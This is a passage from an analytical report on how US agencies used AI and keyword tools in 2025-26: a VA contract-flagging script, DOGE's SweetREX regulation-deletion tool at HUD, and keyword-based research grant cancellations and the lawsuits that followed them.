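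ProPublica found that every clarification based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly. If a programmer corrects only the misses, each revision tends to lengthen the list, and false flags like the one on the ceiling lifts stay on it. To find the false flags, Lavingia would have needed people who knew the contracts to check a sample of the results, including those marked "munchable".

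### What the script can be shown to have caused

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and by June 2025 VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 overall. In early March, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) had already announced 585 cancellations after a review of nearly 2,000 professional services contracts. Lavingia did not start work until 17 March, so his script cannot have selected most of the 600 unless officials later replaced most of that earlier list.

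Reporters found that VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. GIJN describes how they looked up the contracts on public contracting websites, checked whether and when VA had cancelled them, and tried to speak to people who knew what the contracts did. One cancelled contract maintained a gene sequencing device used to develop better cancer treatments. Another, with Columbia University, paid for blood sample analysis in a VA research project. Others helped VA recruit nurses and measure and improve the care they give.

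This figure was a minimum, because VA had not released a reliable list of cancellations that reporters could check. It is still weak evidence that the script caused the cancellations. If officials had drawn 600 of VA's 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 would have been among the 2,000 that the script flagged. The real overlap should be larger even if nobody looked at Lavingia's list, because he and the officials were both looking for administrative and support work.

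A contract's end date also does not show whether the script caused its cancellation. A VA spokesperson quoted in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) said that winding down a contract can take months. A contract that ended in May may therefore have been on a list in February. Showing that the script caused a cancellation would require a document in which an official chose the contract because of the flag, or at least evidence that nobody had proposed ending it before 18 March. ProPublica reported neither. Many VA employees told its reporters that they could not see who made the final decisions.

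ProPublica reported that DOGE had marked a contract for a cancer registry, which collects information on patients' treatment, "for immediate termination", but it did not say that the script had picked the contract.

The number of contracts VA terminated is uncertain. The Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) published a letter citing more than 650 terminations in federal databases. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Military Times, 2026) reports that VA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, later counted 435, plus 100 that VA had reversed.

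| What the figure covers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts that the script flagged | more than 2,000 | ProPublica |
| Flagged contracts that reporters confirmed VA had cancelled | at least two dozen | ProPublica |
| Cancellations VA announced in early March 2025 | 585 | Department of Veterans Affairs |
| Terminations from 20 January to 30 May 2025 in federal databases | more than 650 | Senate Committee on Veterans’ Affairs |
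| Terminations that stood, by the inspector general's count | 435 | Military Times |
| Terminations that VA later reversed | 100 | Military Times |

### Lavingia's defence, and the time staff had to object

Lavingia responded to the criticism by saying he had made a list for other people to check. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica, comparing it to following Google Maps directions into a lake. He gave VA employees the results with the munchable contracts listed first, and said no contract ended "without human review". VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, also said staff had reviewed everything on the munchable list before deciding.

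If they did so carefully, the errors may have wasted little more than reading time. But ProPublica's reports do not show how long reviewers had for this list or how many flags they rejected, and a list sorted that way makes automation bias more likely. The best evidence about how VA reviewed proposed cuts comes from the weeks before Lavingia arrived.

On 21 February, VA officials received 1,049 contract actions (a term that can include single orders under a larger contract) and had under 11 hours to review them, get approval and report back. Giving each one half an hour would have taken about 48 people working without a break. The department had a sensible questionnaire, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a commentary blog's account of the inspector general's report. The questionnaire asked whether a contract provided direct care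 to veterans, needed skills that VA could not hire, or was only administrative support. These questions resemble Lavingia's, but VA put them to people who could find out the answers.

Some offices missed the deadline. On 25 February VA's senior advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway, Military Times reports.

According to one internal email, staff who wanted to save a contract had to justify it in a single sentence of no more than 255 characters, or roughly 40 words, showing that it was essential to the health service's statutory purposes. One employee recalled having just a few hours to respond. The New York Times reported, in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, that VA leaders had in many cases cut contracts over staff objections.

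Steven Lieberman, the acting head of VA's health service, had more success challenging the cuts. On the morning of 25 February, VA Secretary Doug Collins announced nearly $2 billion of cancellations on social media, saying VA would stop paying consultants to make slides and write meeting minutes. Within two hours, Lieberman warned colleagues by email that over 100 of the cuts could seriously damage clinical trials and harm cancer treatment and suicide prevention. A contracting official then told staff to halt all terminations in progress. ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities* reported that VA had already withdrawn some of its stop-work orders. In March, VA announced 585 cancellations, down from more than 870 contracts on a leaked list.

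People who knew the programmes did catch serious mistakes, but they caught some only after VA had begun to cancel the contracts. Officials had also proposed cuts to important services weeks before Lavingia wrote the script, which is a reason not to blame the script too heavily. On 25 February, for example, VA ended a contract for auditing the invoices of companies that examine veterans for disability claims, and took about six months to reinstate it. The script later flagged many contracts of this kind as "soft services".

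Lavingia put the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, in late March, which allowed at least some outside checking. He said that Musk had approved its release. VA contractors then wrote to ask him how to protect their contracts, or why they had lost them. He lost his access on 9 May after speaking to a magazine about his work. Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025) reports that he had also built tools to help VA with its layoffs. VA would not comment on his dismissal or say whether it would keep using the script.

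### What the inspector general examined

VA has defended the review throughout. Kasperowicz called DOGE's vetting of contracts a "commonsense precedent". He said that employees, including career specialists responsible for the contracts, made decisions through "careful and methodical multilevel reviews". He also said that VA would typically end contracts that were wasteful, duplicative or for work it could do itself, and would not cancel services to veterans without a contingency plan.

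Lawmakers doubted this. ProPublica reported that, at a forum in June 2025, Benjamin Ambrose described losing a contract under which he fixed errors between VA computer systems that stopped veterans from receiving benefits. He said nobody left at the department did this work.

In a letter dated 13 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, asked the inspector general to investigate. They requested the recipient and purpose of each terminated contract that Lavingia had identified. They also asked what instructions he had received, who had approved his code, how he had protected personal data, and whether any use of AI had broken the rules. Finally, they asked what part career experts had played and what the plans were for replacing lost services.

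Much of the inspector general's September 2026 report concerned the lists that VA had sent to Congress. In the first, sent in May 2025, VA claimed 446 terminations worth $120.9 billion. It had never terminated 78 of these contracts and had reversed 11 of the terminations. It had also valued one contract at more than $21 billion when the true figure was just over $74 million. A contracting official blamed a faulty VA dashboard, and another official said that some of the employees involved did not understand contracting terms.

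Neither official linked these errors to Lavingia's script. But because the department itself sent Congress inflated figures, it is harder to rely on his assurance that VA staff had corrected the values his model got wrong.

A second list, in July, counted 1,667 contracts as terminated or being terminated by VA. The inspector general found 366 terminations, 17 of them later reversed. According to Bureaucracy Times, most of the other entries were supply contracts that had ended normally, for items such as prosthetics, surgical implants and wheelchair ramps. A VA official told investigators that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended".

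Of the 435 contracts that stayed terminated, 375 were for consulting services, such as management advice and strategic communications. This is much closer to Collins's description of the cuts than to the senators' preliminary finding that most of the contracts they examined served veterans directly or supported critical operations. The two counts covered different sets of contracts, and a consulting contract can still support something important, but the senators' finding now looks too strong as a description of the cuts as a whole.

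Contracting officers had also generally followed the acquisition rules, but those rules allow termination for convenience, so following them does not show that anyone chose well which contracts to cancel.

VA responded that it had saved more than $1 billion with "no negative impact whatsoever" on care and benefits. The inspector general had not calculated any savings. The contracts were worth $1.1 billion over their full terms, including money VA had already paid. Together, 117 of the settlements with suppliers cost about $10.6 million.

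The report made no recommendations. Military Times and Bureaucracy Times mention no finding on Lavingia's script in their articles about the report, and neither includes the list of terminated contracts the senators had asked for.

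## A tool that recommends which federal regulations to delete

At the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), DOGE introduced a tool called SweetREX, which compares each section of the department's regulations with the statute it is based on, then recommends keeping the section or deleting all or part of it. DOGE described the tool on the title slide of its presentation as an "AI solution for regulation extermination". The developers gave the model far better material than Fox or Lavingia had used. They also gave agency staff a proper form for recording objections, although the form made keeping a regulation more work than deleting one.

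HUD released its documents on the tool to Democracy Forward, an advocacy group that has sued the department for records about AI. The file, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, contains a guide for reviewers, examples from the review spreadsheet and DOGE's slides. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* adds comments from two unnamed critics familiar with the documents.

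The tool, SweetREX, is named after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. At HUD he worked on rules for public housing and Native American programmes. The Independent reported that he had compiled a spreadsheet of places where AI suggested the department might have "overreached". In August 2025 he told officials from several agencies that the tool mainly used Google's Gemini models, according to a WIRED report quoted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*.

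By then HUD staff had been reviewing spreadsheets for at least two months. In late May and early June 2025, Scott Langmack forwarded emails titled "HUD Dereg Spreadsheets" with instructions attached. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* infers that AI had produced the spreadsheets. This is very likely right, because the released file contains the same instructions alongside the SweetREX slides.

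### What the model reads and what it answers

Each section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force, belongs to a larger part, and each part cites the laws that authorise it. The program follows those citations to the online U.S. Code and gives the model the statutory text for both the part and the section. The model then answers YES or NO under the heading "Statutorily Required". According to DOGE's feature list, the tool also summarises the section, picks out the most relevant statutory provisions and gives a rationale. A reviewer can check the model's reading against those provisions, whereas nobody could check ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI in this way.

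DOGE's slide on the model's inputs lists only statutory text, not court decisions, figures on costs and benefits, or the agency's explanation for issuing the rule. The example on the slide is HUD's ethics code, which restricts employees from holding a financial interest in housing that the department subsidises. That code is based partly on executive orders, so a model that looked only for a statutory requirement could miss some of its legal basis.

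A more basic problem with the question is that an agency may lawfully issue many rules that no statute requires. Suppose Congress tells HUD to make landlords give tenants "reasonable notice" and HUD sets the period at 30 days. The statute does not require 30 days, so a model could truthfully answer NO. But HUD may have had the authority to choose a number, and without one landlords and tenants would have to argue about what is reasonable. The reviewer guide confuses rules that no statute requires with rules that no statute authorises when it describes a section marked NO as one that "lacks a statutory basis".

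DOGE says it drew its criteria partly from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can still give agencies discretion under the decision. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the Court had described only vaguely how Congress can do so, and thought it "infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgements about this. That may be too strong, since a model can often find the words that give an agency a choice. But users have to ask it whether the statute permits the rule as well as whether the statute requires it.

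One of FedScoop's sources suspects that DOGE's prompt pushed the model towards deletion. The prompt ran to more than 8,000 words, and HUD withheld it under an exemption that protects internal deliberations, so outsiders can't examine it as they could Lavingia's published script. The department also withheld the contents of a slide titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance".

### Nine criteria

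The guide lists nine reasons for finding that a regulation does not comply. The first seven follow the classes of regulation in Executive Order 14219, the February 2025 order on reviewing regulations. DOGE added the last two, on redundancy and race.

Redundancy is the easiest criterion to check. A regulation meets it if it only restates the statute "without adding substantive clarification or implementation detail", and a reviewer can compare the two texts. The criterion on race also concerns the rule's wording, specifically whether it explicitly uses racial classifications or treats people differently by race. Even this can mislead someone who does not know the field. Sweet was working on Native American housing, and the Supreme Court has long treated membership of a recognised tribe as a political status rather than a racial one.

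Four criteria involve harder legal questions. A regulation fails if it lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute, raises serious constitutional concerns, rests on an unlawful delegation of Congress's power, or settles a major social, political or economic issue without clear authorisation. A court can rule on these questions, but good lawyers will disagree about some sections. A model could usefully assemble the relevant provisions for them, but its YES or NO is an opinion that a lawyer still has to check.

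The other three criteria call for policy judgements:

- Do the costs to private parties appear to outweigh the public benefits?
- Does the rule harm national interests by unjustifiably impeding things such as innovation or economic development?
- Does it place undue burdens on small businesses or private enterprise?

The guide says that each of these involves a "high-level" policy judgement or consideration. Officials can defend such a judgement in court if they examined the evidence. But the statutory text that DOGE gave the model will rarely show what a housing rule costs a landlord or how many tenants it protects. According to another slide, the draft documents would include a "basic economic impact", with a more complex analysis "in a month or so", after the model had already made its recommendation. Lavingia's question about contract prices also required information that the model lacked.

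Tentative wording also broadens the criteria. A regulation can fail because it "may extend" beyond the statute, "potentially exceeds" federal power, or has costs that "appear to outweigh" its benefits. Fox similarly broadened his question with the words "at all". A regulation may also fail as redundant if it stays close to its statute, or for going too far if it adds detail. A rule can avoid both problems by adding useful detail that the statute allows, but recognising such a rule takes knowledge of how people use it.

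### The work of keeping a rule

HUD's reviewers worked through a spreadsheet with one row for each section. They chose AGREE or DISAGREE with the model's finding, or EXCLUDE if, for example, another rulemaking was already dealing with the section. The guide told them to treat the proposed deletions as "the default case".

DOGE's example of a partial deletion comes from the federal sugar programme, which limits how much sugar each processor may sell. It puts brackets around two paragraphs to be removed from a section on penalties. One of them makes a processor that knowingly sells more than its allocation liable for three times the market value of the sugar involved.

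If the official reviewing this section is happy to lose that penalty, she can leave the columns for objections empty, and the paragraph stays on the list of deletions. To keep it, she must enter its number under "Elimination Reversal" and write three or four sentences on why it is essential to the agency's mission, its legal obligations or the integrity of the programme. To delete another paragraph that the model had not marked for deletion, she would need to write about one sentence.

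Deleting the paragraph ends the penalty unless the statute already sets it, in which case processors remain liable. The official can allow the deletion without finding out whether the statute does.

The same imbalance applies to whole sections. If the model had marked the entire sugar section as not required, a reviewer who chose AGREE would have finished the policy review apart from some routine columns, while one who chose DISAGREE would have had to write a justification and then check the section paragraph by paragraph.

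| Model's finding | Reviewer's choice | Result | Explanation | What the reviewer does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | Agree | Delete | None | Legal recommendation and contact details |
| Not required | Disagree | Keep | Three to four sentences | Check each paragraph for deletion |
| Required | Agree | Keep | None | Check each paragraph for deletion |
| Required | Disagree | Delete | About one sentence | Legal recommendation and contact details |

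Deleting is therefore the shorter process, whatever the model finds. The buttons are also easy to confuse, because a reviewer who wants to keep two neighbouring sections may have to choose DISAGREE for one and AGREE for the other. A reviewer who thinks a rule needs rewriting has a separate option, which the guide describes as "a last resort".

There is a reasonable case for some of this. The president had ordered agencies to reduce regulation, and asking an official to explain why a rule should stay is a fair way to find rules that are kept out of habit. Three or four sentences are not many, but they are better than the single sentence of 255 characters that VA allowed staff who wanted to save a contract.

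The explanations become a burden when there are many rows. If each takes ten minutes, a reviewer who wants to keep 500 sections against the model's advice must spend about 83 hours writing, or two full working weeks, while a colleague who agrees with all 500 deletions has nothing to write. Experiments have also shown that people tend to leave a preset choice alone, so reviewers are less likely to object to a mistaken recommendation to delete than to a mistaken recommendation to keep.

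Under *State Farm*, however, an agency must have reasons for a repeal, and the lack of an objection in a spreadsheet is not a reason. HUD could have corrected the imbalance with little effort by asking reviewers for a two-sentence explanation in every case, whichever way they decided.

### DOGE's reply that agency teams decide

DOGE anticipated concerns about who was in control. It put "Agency Policy and Legal Teams Make All The Decisions" on two of its slides, and on another it told reviewers that they were in full control of which regulations stayed. The process partly supports this claim, since policy staff could reject any recommendation, lawyers had to sign off separately, and a reviewer who disagreed with an earlier one could mark the row as a conflict to resolve. By comparison, NEH's acting chairman received a list of grants without knowing how Fox had produced it.

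In a presentation dated 1 July 2025, DOGE described a smaller role for staff. It estimated that about half of all federal regulations could be eliminated, mostly through the automated tool "with some staff feedback". That wording is The Washington Post's paraphrase, quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. The two descriptions are compatible if reviewers agree with nearly everything the tool recommends. The best evidence of real control would be the number of recommendations that HUD staff rejected, but neither the released documents nor the press reports include it.

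### From the spreadsheet to a final rule

SweetREX was also meant to write the legal documents. Once reviewers had finished, it would produce a marked-up copy of the regulation and two alternative drafts. One was a notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites public comment before the agency decides. The other was a direct final rule, which an agency publishes without a prior proposal and normally withdraws if it receives a significant objection. DOGE supplied both drafts because the extra effort was "minimal".

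That convenience carries some risk, because the direct route suits only changes that nobody is likely to contest. The guide does tell reviewers to recommend a notice of proposed rulemaking for anything controversial or important, and the lawyers were supposed to edit every draft before sending it to the White House office that reviews regulations.

Part of the reasoning for these drafts came from the spreadsheet. According to a note beside the explanation column, the tool will use the text entered there to draft the rule. A model could therefore expand one sentence in favour of deletion into several paragraphs of official justification after the decision had been made. A lawyer can make those paragraphs the agency's own reasons by checking them against the evidence, but if the lawyer only tidies the prose, the agency may be left with an argument that no official has considered.

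After the comment period, the tool would group similar comments, summarise their arguments and prepare responses. The legal team would select the arguments for the final rule, and the tool would email a draft within minutes. At a panel in July 2026, Coglianese, the law professor who had criticised Lavingia's prompt, said that contractors once photocopied comments and cut them up to sort them by hand, and that software now does this quickly and rather effectively. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) also reports that Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warned that officials could use similar tools to discard comments that mention race or gender.

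Walter offered no example of an agency doing so. A more ordinary danger is that the model groups a detailed comment from an engineer or a housing lawyer with thousands of form letters and loses the point that made it different. An agency must answer significant comments even when only one person makes them, so someone would need to read a sample from each group and look separately for comments that fit no group.

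DOGE also told HUD that its "evidence-backed flags protect you in court". On the same panel, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, disagreed, arguing that judges may struggle to decide whether an agency reasoned properly if nobody knows how the model reached its result. Both claims depend on what the reviewers did. A correctly identified statutory provision helps an agency's lawyers however the model found it, but they have nothing to cite for a flag based on costs if the model saw no cost figures.

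### The claim of 93 per cent

On one slide, DOGE promises "93% Time Savings" and a fifteenfold increase in output. It based both figures on estimates of the hours lawyers need for four tasks, with and without the tool. The estimates are headed "Average Hours Required Per Regulatory Section".

The scanned text of this slide is garbled. It gives totals of 30 hours without the tool and 1.2 with it, which would be a saving of 96 per cent and a 25-fold increase. FedScoop gives 36 hours and 2.4, and these match the advertised figures exactly:

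- 2.4 ÷ 36 is about 0.067, a saving of 93 per cent.
- 36 ÷ 2.4 is 15.

FedScoop describes the 36 hours without the tool and 2.4 hours with it as the time for reviewing more than 100,000 comments, but they are more likely the totals for all four tasks. The legible entries for drafting a proposal, analysing comments and drafting the final rule are 10 hours each without the tool, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 hours with it. That would leave 6 hours without the tool and 1.2 with it for the first task, researching what the statute requires. If so, DOGE allowed twelve minutes for the comments. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) similarly reports that the tool could process more than 100,000 comments in under half an hour.

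The arithmetic is correct, but the starting figures are doubtful. Lawyers would have to deal with nearly three comments every second to get through 100,000 in 10 hours. The former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions about comment review "wildly incorrect" and said the work often took weeks, even on rules the department wanted quickly. Counting comments per section is also odd, because the public comments on a whole proposal, which may cover dozens of sections.

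If the real baseline is longer, the saving could be larger than DOGE claimed. But DOGE also allowed only half an hour for a lawyer to read each of the two drafts, compare it with the statute and correct it. If each review took three hours instead, the total would rise from 2.4 hours to 7.4, and the saving would fall to 79 per cent, which would still be substantial. Neither review time comes from timing real reviewers.

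### The plan to delete half of all federal regulations

The July presentation covered far more than HUD. DOGE planned to examine roughly 200,000 federal regulations and remove about 100,000 of them by January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. Agencies had until 1 September 2025 to prepare their lists, which DOGE would then combine. DOGE estimated that the cuts would save $1.5 trillion a year. Thubron reports these details in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, citing The Washington Post.

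DOGE set the 50 per cent figure before most agencies had submitted a list. It may have been a forecast based on early results, but it could easily have become a quota. An official who found that only a tenth of her agency's rules lacked a legal basis would then seem to have fallen short, though she may only have reported what the law requires.

The presentation said that the tool had already completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. If staff made those decisions, the work would have taken about 1,300 hours at 1.2 hours a section, the probable figure on DOGE's slide. That is equivalent to sixteen people working full time for two weeks. If DOGE was counting the model's recommendations, it didn't need a team that size, but calling them "decisions" was inaccurate.

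DOGE said the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders and other financial companies. That figure does not show how many deregulations there were or whether any took effect.

Three HUD employees confirmed to the Post that the department had recently used the tool on at least hundreds of lines of regulation. One of them said the tool had made several errors, misreading the language and wrongly concluding that the drafters had misunderstood the law. Staff who knew the rules evidently caught these mistakes. This one anonymous account gives no error rate, and it would not include mistakes that nobody noticed.

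James Burnham, formerly DOGE's chief lawyer, defended the approach as a logical way to make progress in limited time, according to Avaz's *Trampova administracija koristi alat umjetne inteligencije kako bi smanjila polovinu saveznih propisa*. A White House spokesman told the Post that officials were exploring every option and that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit".

### What agencies had repealed by late 2026

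Agencies did cut many rules, though apparently far fewer than 100,000. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations, published the first results in *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*. It counted 646 deregulatory actions from Trump's inauguration to the end of September 2025, of which 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. The 646 also include changes to guidance and policies, according to OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*.

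By early July 2026 agencies had completed another 752 rollbacks and planned 702 more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours deregulation, counts only significant rules and finds far fewer. Bolden's *290 Orders In 21 Months* reports that in November the White House put the total since January 2025 at more than 400 rules.

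| What the figure covers | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulatory actions of all kinds | January to September 2025 | 646 | OIRA |
| Actions that changed the Code of Federal Regulations | January to September 2025 | 218 | OIRA |
| Completed rollbacks | October 2025 to early July 2026 | 752 | The Spokesman-Review |
| Significant deregulatory rules | January to June 2026 | 59 | Competitive Enterprise Institute |
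| Federal rules cut | January 2025 to November 2026 | more than 400 | Bolden |

None of these figures uses the same unit as DOGE's 200,000, which probably refers to sections, since SweetREX works section by section. One action can delete many sections or change a few words in one. The 646 and 752 actions add up to about 1,400, so each would have had to delete more than 70 sections on average to remove 100,000. That is implausible because so many of the actions concerned guidance or amended a rule without repealing it. The total also includes about five months of work after the January 2026 deadline.

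It is also hard to credit the savings to a tool that scans rules in bulk. By July 2026 the administration claimed about $1.1 trillion in net savings for the fiscal year, but American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) notes that much of it came from a single rulemaking, the repeal of the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health. That finding was the basis of federal climate rules and a well-known target long before DOGE existed. OIRA had earlier claimed $211.8 billion, but GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* concludes that there is "far less" to the results "than meets the eye".

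OIRA counted 14 deregulatory actions by HUD in the 2025 fiscal year and none by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. If the tool wrote all of the bureau's deregulations, those were presumably drafts or changes that OIRA did not count. Some of HUD's 14 actions may have begun in a SweetREX spreadsheet, but nobody has publicly traced any of them to one. One of FedScoop's sources said that neither the released documents nor the Federal Register showed whether HUD had repealed a rule on the tool's advice. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed SweetREX, and its official list of AI uses does not include the tool.

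The evidence on SweetREX is less complete than the evidence on the humanities grants, where lawyers could trace a sentence from ChatGPT through a spreadsheet to a cancelled award. The SweetREX documents show how DOGE wanted HUD to make decisions, and press reports show that staff used the tool, but neither links it to a published repeal. The slower procedure for repealing regulations helps to explain the difference.

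### A narrower question in 2020

The federal government used software to review regulations before DOGE existed. In 2020, during Trump's first term, the Department of Health and Human Services used it to search for misspellings, references to provisions that no longer existed, and similar errors. That November the department corrected a batch of them in a single final rule.

A reviewer can confirm a broken reference by looking up the provision it cites, without weighing costs against benefits, and loses only a few minutes if the software is wrong. The usual correction also leaves people's rights and duties unchanged. Before correcting the text, an official still has to use some judgement to find out whether a missing provision has moved or Congress has abolished it.

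A clean-up of this kind does little for a government that wants fewer rules. Fixing a citation saves little money, and a president who wants to reduce the burden on business will need officials to make contestable choices. Some of SweetREX's criteria were nearly as easy to check as a broken reference, notably whether a section merely repeats its statute. But DOGE put them on the same list as judgements about national interests and undue burdens, and a section could be marked for deletion on either basis. If HUD had sorted the flags by criterion, lawyers could have dealt with the redundant sections quickly and sent the rest to people with evidence about costs.

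A House bill introduced in January 2026 would have the White House budget office use AI to search for redundant and outdated rules every year, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026). The agency responsible for each rule would decide whether to act on the result, and the bill's supporters say they do not want "automatic cuts". A lawyer can check whether a rule is redundant by reading the statute, but to decide whether it is outdated, the agency would also have to find out who still relies on it.

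## Health and science grants screened by keyword, form letter and model

In 2025 several US agencies chose which research grants to cancel by searching the grants' text for words such as "equity" and "diversity". A word search is a cruder tool than ChatGPT, so these cancellations help to distinguish the problems caused by a language model from those of any hurried review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has also said that it uses AI to screen grants, but has disclosed much less about how that works.

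### A senator's word list

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine, had the longest list of search terms. According to Higher Ed Dive, a news site about universities, the NSF took them from a 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who accused the agency of politicising science. Cruz's committee had used a programming tool to search more than 32,000 NSF grants. It flagged 3,483 of them, worth more than $2 billion, according to NCSA's *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage*.

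The list contained hundreds of terms. Some, such as "hate speech", have a fairly narrow use, but the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* also lists "institutional", "historically", "ally" and "traumatic". An engineer might write about traumatic brain injury, and almost anyone who studies human subjects will mention an institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics committee.

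NSF cancelled a grant titled "Effects of Leaf Diversity on Aquatic Insect Colonizer Diversity". It also cancelled one for a study of diversity in the partnership between plants such as peas and the bacteria in their roots. Lawyers for the researchers say NSF targeted such projects because they contained the word "diversity", according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

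They are probably right, but NSF has not told the court which term matched which grant. The search may have matched something other than the title, because NSF asks applicants to describe how their research will benefit society, and many mention students from under-represented groups. It is also unclear how common such mistakes were. A review of terminated NSF grants found 103 titles containing "diversity" or "diverse" and 111 containing "community", a word ecologists use for species that live together.

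The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the medical research agency within HHS, linked some cancellations to particular terms. It ended an $800,000 grant at the University of California, San Francisco, for a study of discrimination and the health of older gay men, because the title contained "structural racism". It also cut about $256,000 from a project at the university's Irvine campus to recruit and retain minority students in science, because of the phrase "workforce diversity". In both cases the search found the kind of project NIH was looking for, and the dispute is over whether NIH could lawfully end a grant for that reason.

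NIH's list of unwanted subjects began with DEI and by spring 2025 had grown to include China, vaccine hesitancy, COVID-19, climate change and "influencing public opinion", according to a proposed court order in Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Plaintiffs Appendix re Memorandum of Law* (2025).

Agencies sometimes terminated grants for language they had asked for. In April 2025 NIH terminated a $36 million dementia grant, led by a professor at the University of California, Davis, for focusing on diversity. CalMatters reported that the first Trump administration had required applicants to include that focus, and NIH restored the grant soon afterwards. An official who knew the programme's history would have known about the requirement, which neither a word search nor a model could have discovered from the grant's text.

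### Letters without reasons

Recipients learned very little from the letters that ended their grants. Those from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and NSF did little more than repeat the priorities clause in the government-wide grant rules. An ecologist could have explained that "diversity" referred to leaves, but only if the letter had mentioned the word.

In July 2026 NSF, NIH, NEH, and the Departments of Defense and Transportation formally admitted how they had chosen grants held by University of California researchers. They agreed to these statements of fact instead of going through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. The researchers' lawyers quote the statements in Farella Braun + Martel's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

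The agencies agreed that they had used search terms and "general criteria, rather than a grant-specific assessment". They had sent form letters without considering how much individual researchers depended on the money. No recipient had broken the terms of a grant. The agencies had chosen to cut projects that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration". CalMatters' *White House admits it used keywords* (2026) reports that more than a thousand grants were terminated at the university.

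### *Thakur v. Trump*

The agencies made these admissions in a lawsuit that six University of California researchers filed in June 2025. The lead plaintiff, Neeta Thakur, is a physician who had an EPA grant. On 23 June 2025 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ordered EPA, NSF and NEH to restore the university's grants while the case continued. In September she extended the order to NIH and the Departments of Defense and Transportation, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*.

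Lin provisionally recognised two classes of researchers, and a researcher can belong to both. The Form Termination Class covers those who lost a grant through a form letter that gave no reason specific to that grant. The DEI Termination Class covers those who lost a grant because of the president's orders on DEI.

For the first class, Lin found that ending grants this way was probably arbitrary and capricious. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that part of her order because the claim probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The judges therefore did not consider whether the form letters were adequate, but their ruling makes such letters harder to challenge.

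The DEI class won on appeal on First Amendment free-speech grounds. The government may decide which programmes to fund and design them to promote some activities and not others. But once it pays private people to express their own ideas, it may not penalise any of them for their viewpoint. The judges relied on a case in which a public university paid the printing costs of student newspapers but refused to pay for a Christian one.

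The government replied that it had only stopped funding "DEI programs", in effect treating each grant as a separate programme. The court rejected this because the agencies had picked out individual grants across many programmes. That seems right, since otherwise an agency could avoid the rule by labelling any grant it disliked as a programme. The judges also held that DEI is itself a viewpoint, because the term implies that excluding disadvantaged groups is undesirable. This reasoning is easier to accept for a project that promotes diversity than for one that only studies a minority group, but the agencies had admitted that they presumed a grant's viewpoint from its subject.

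Better screening would not have stopped NSF from selecting grants by viewpoint. A model that left the leaf study alone and flagged only projects that openly argued for DEI would have produced fewer absurd results, but it would have made the selection by viewpoint even more precise.

Officials also cancelled hundreds of NEH grants that nobody had marked as DEI. A University of California researcher with one of those grants might belong only to the form-letter class and so lose the protection of Lin's order, while a colleague whose grant the government had linked to DEI kept it.

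The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on 16 November 2026, according to its docket for *No. 26-210* (2026). It gave no reasons, and a refusal does not mean that the justices agree with the lower court. The challenged order is also provisional. Both sides have asked Lin for a final judgment, and she scheduled a hearing for 20 October. The government still argues that the First Amendment does not apply to grants awarded by competition, according to Law360's *DOJ Seeks To Beat UC Researchers' Challenge Of Grant Axings*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) also argues that the law leaves terminations to an agency's discretion.

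Under a proposed settlement described in Lieff Cabraser's *EPA and UC Researchers Reach Proposed Settlement of EPA-Related Claims* (2026), EPA could terminate 24 grants only for specified breaches of their terms, and only after giving proper notice.

### The Massachusetts ruling on changed priorities

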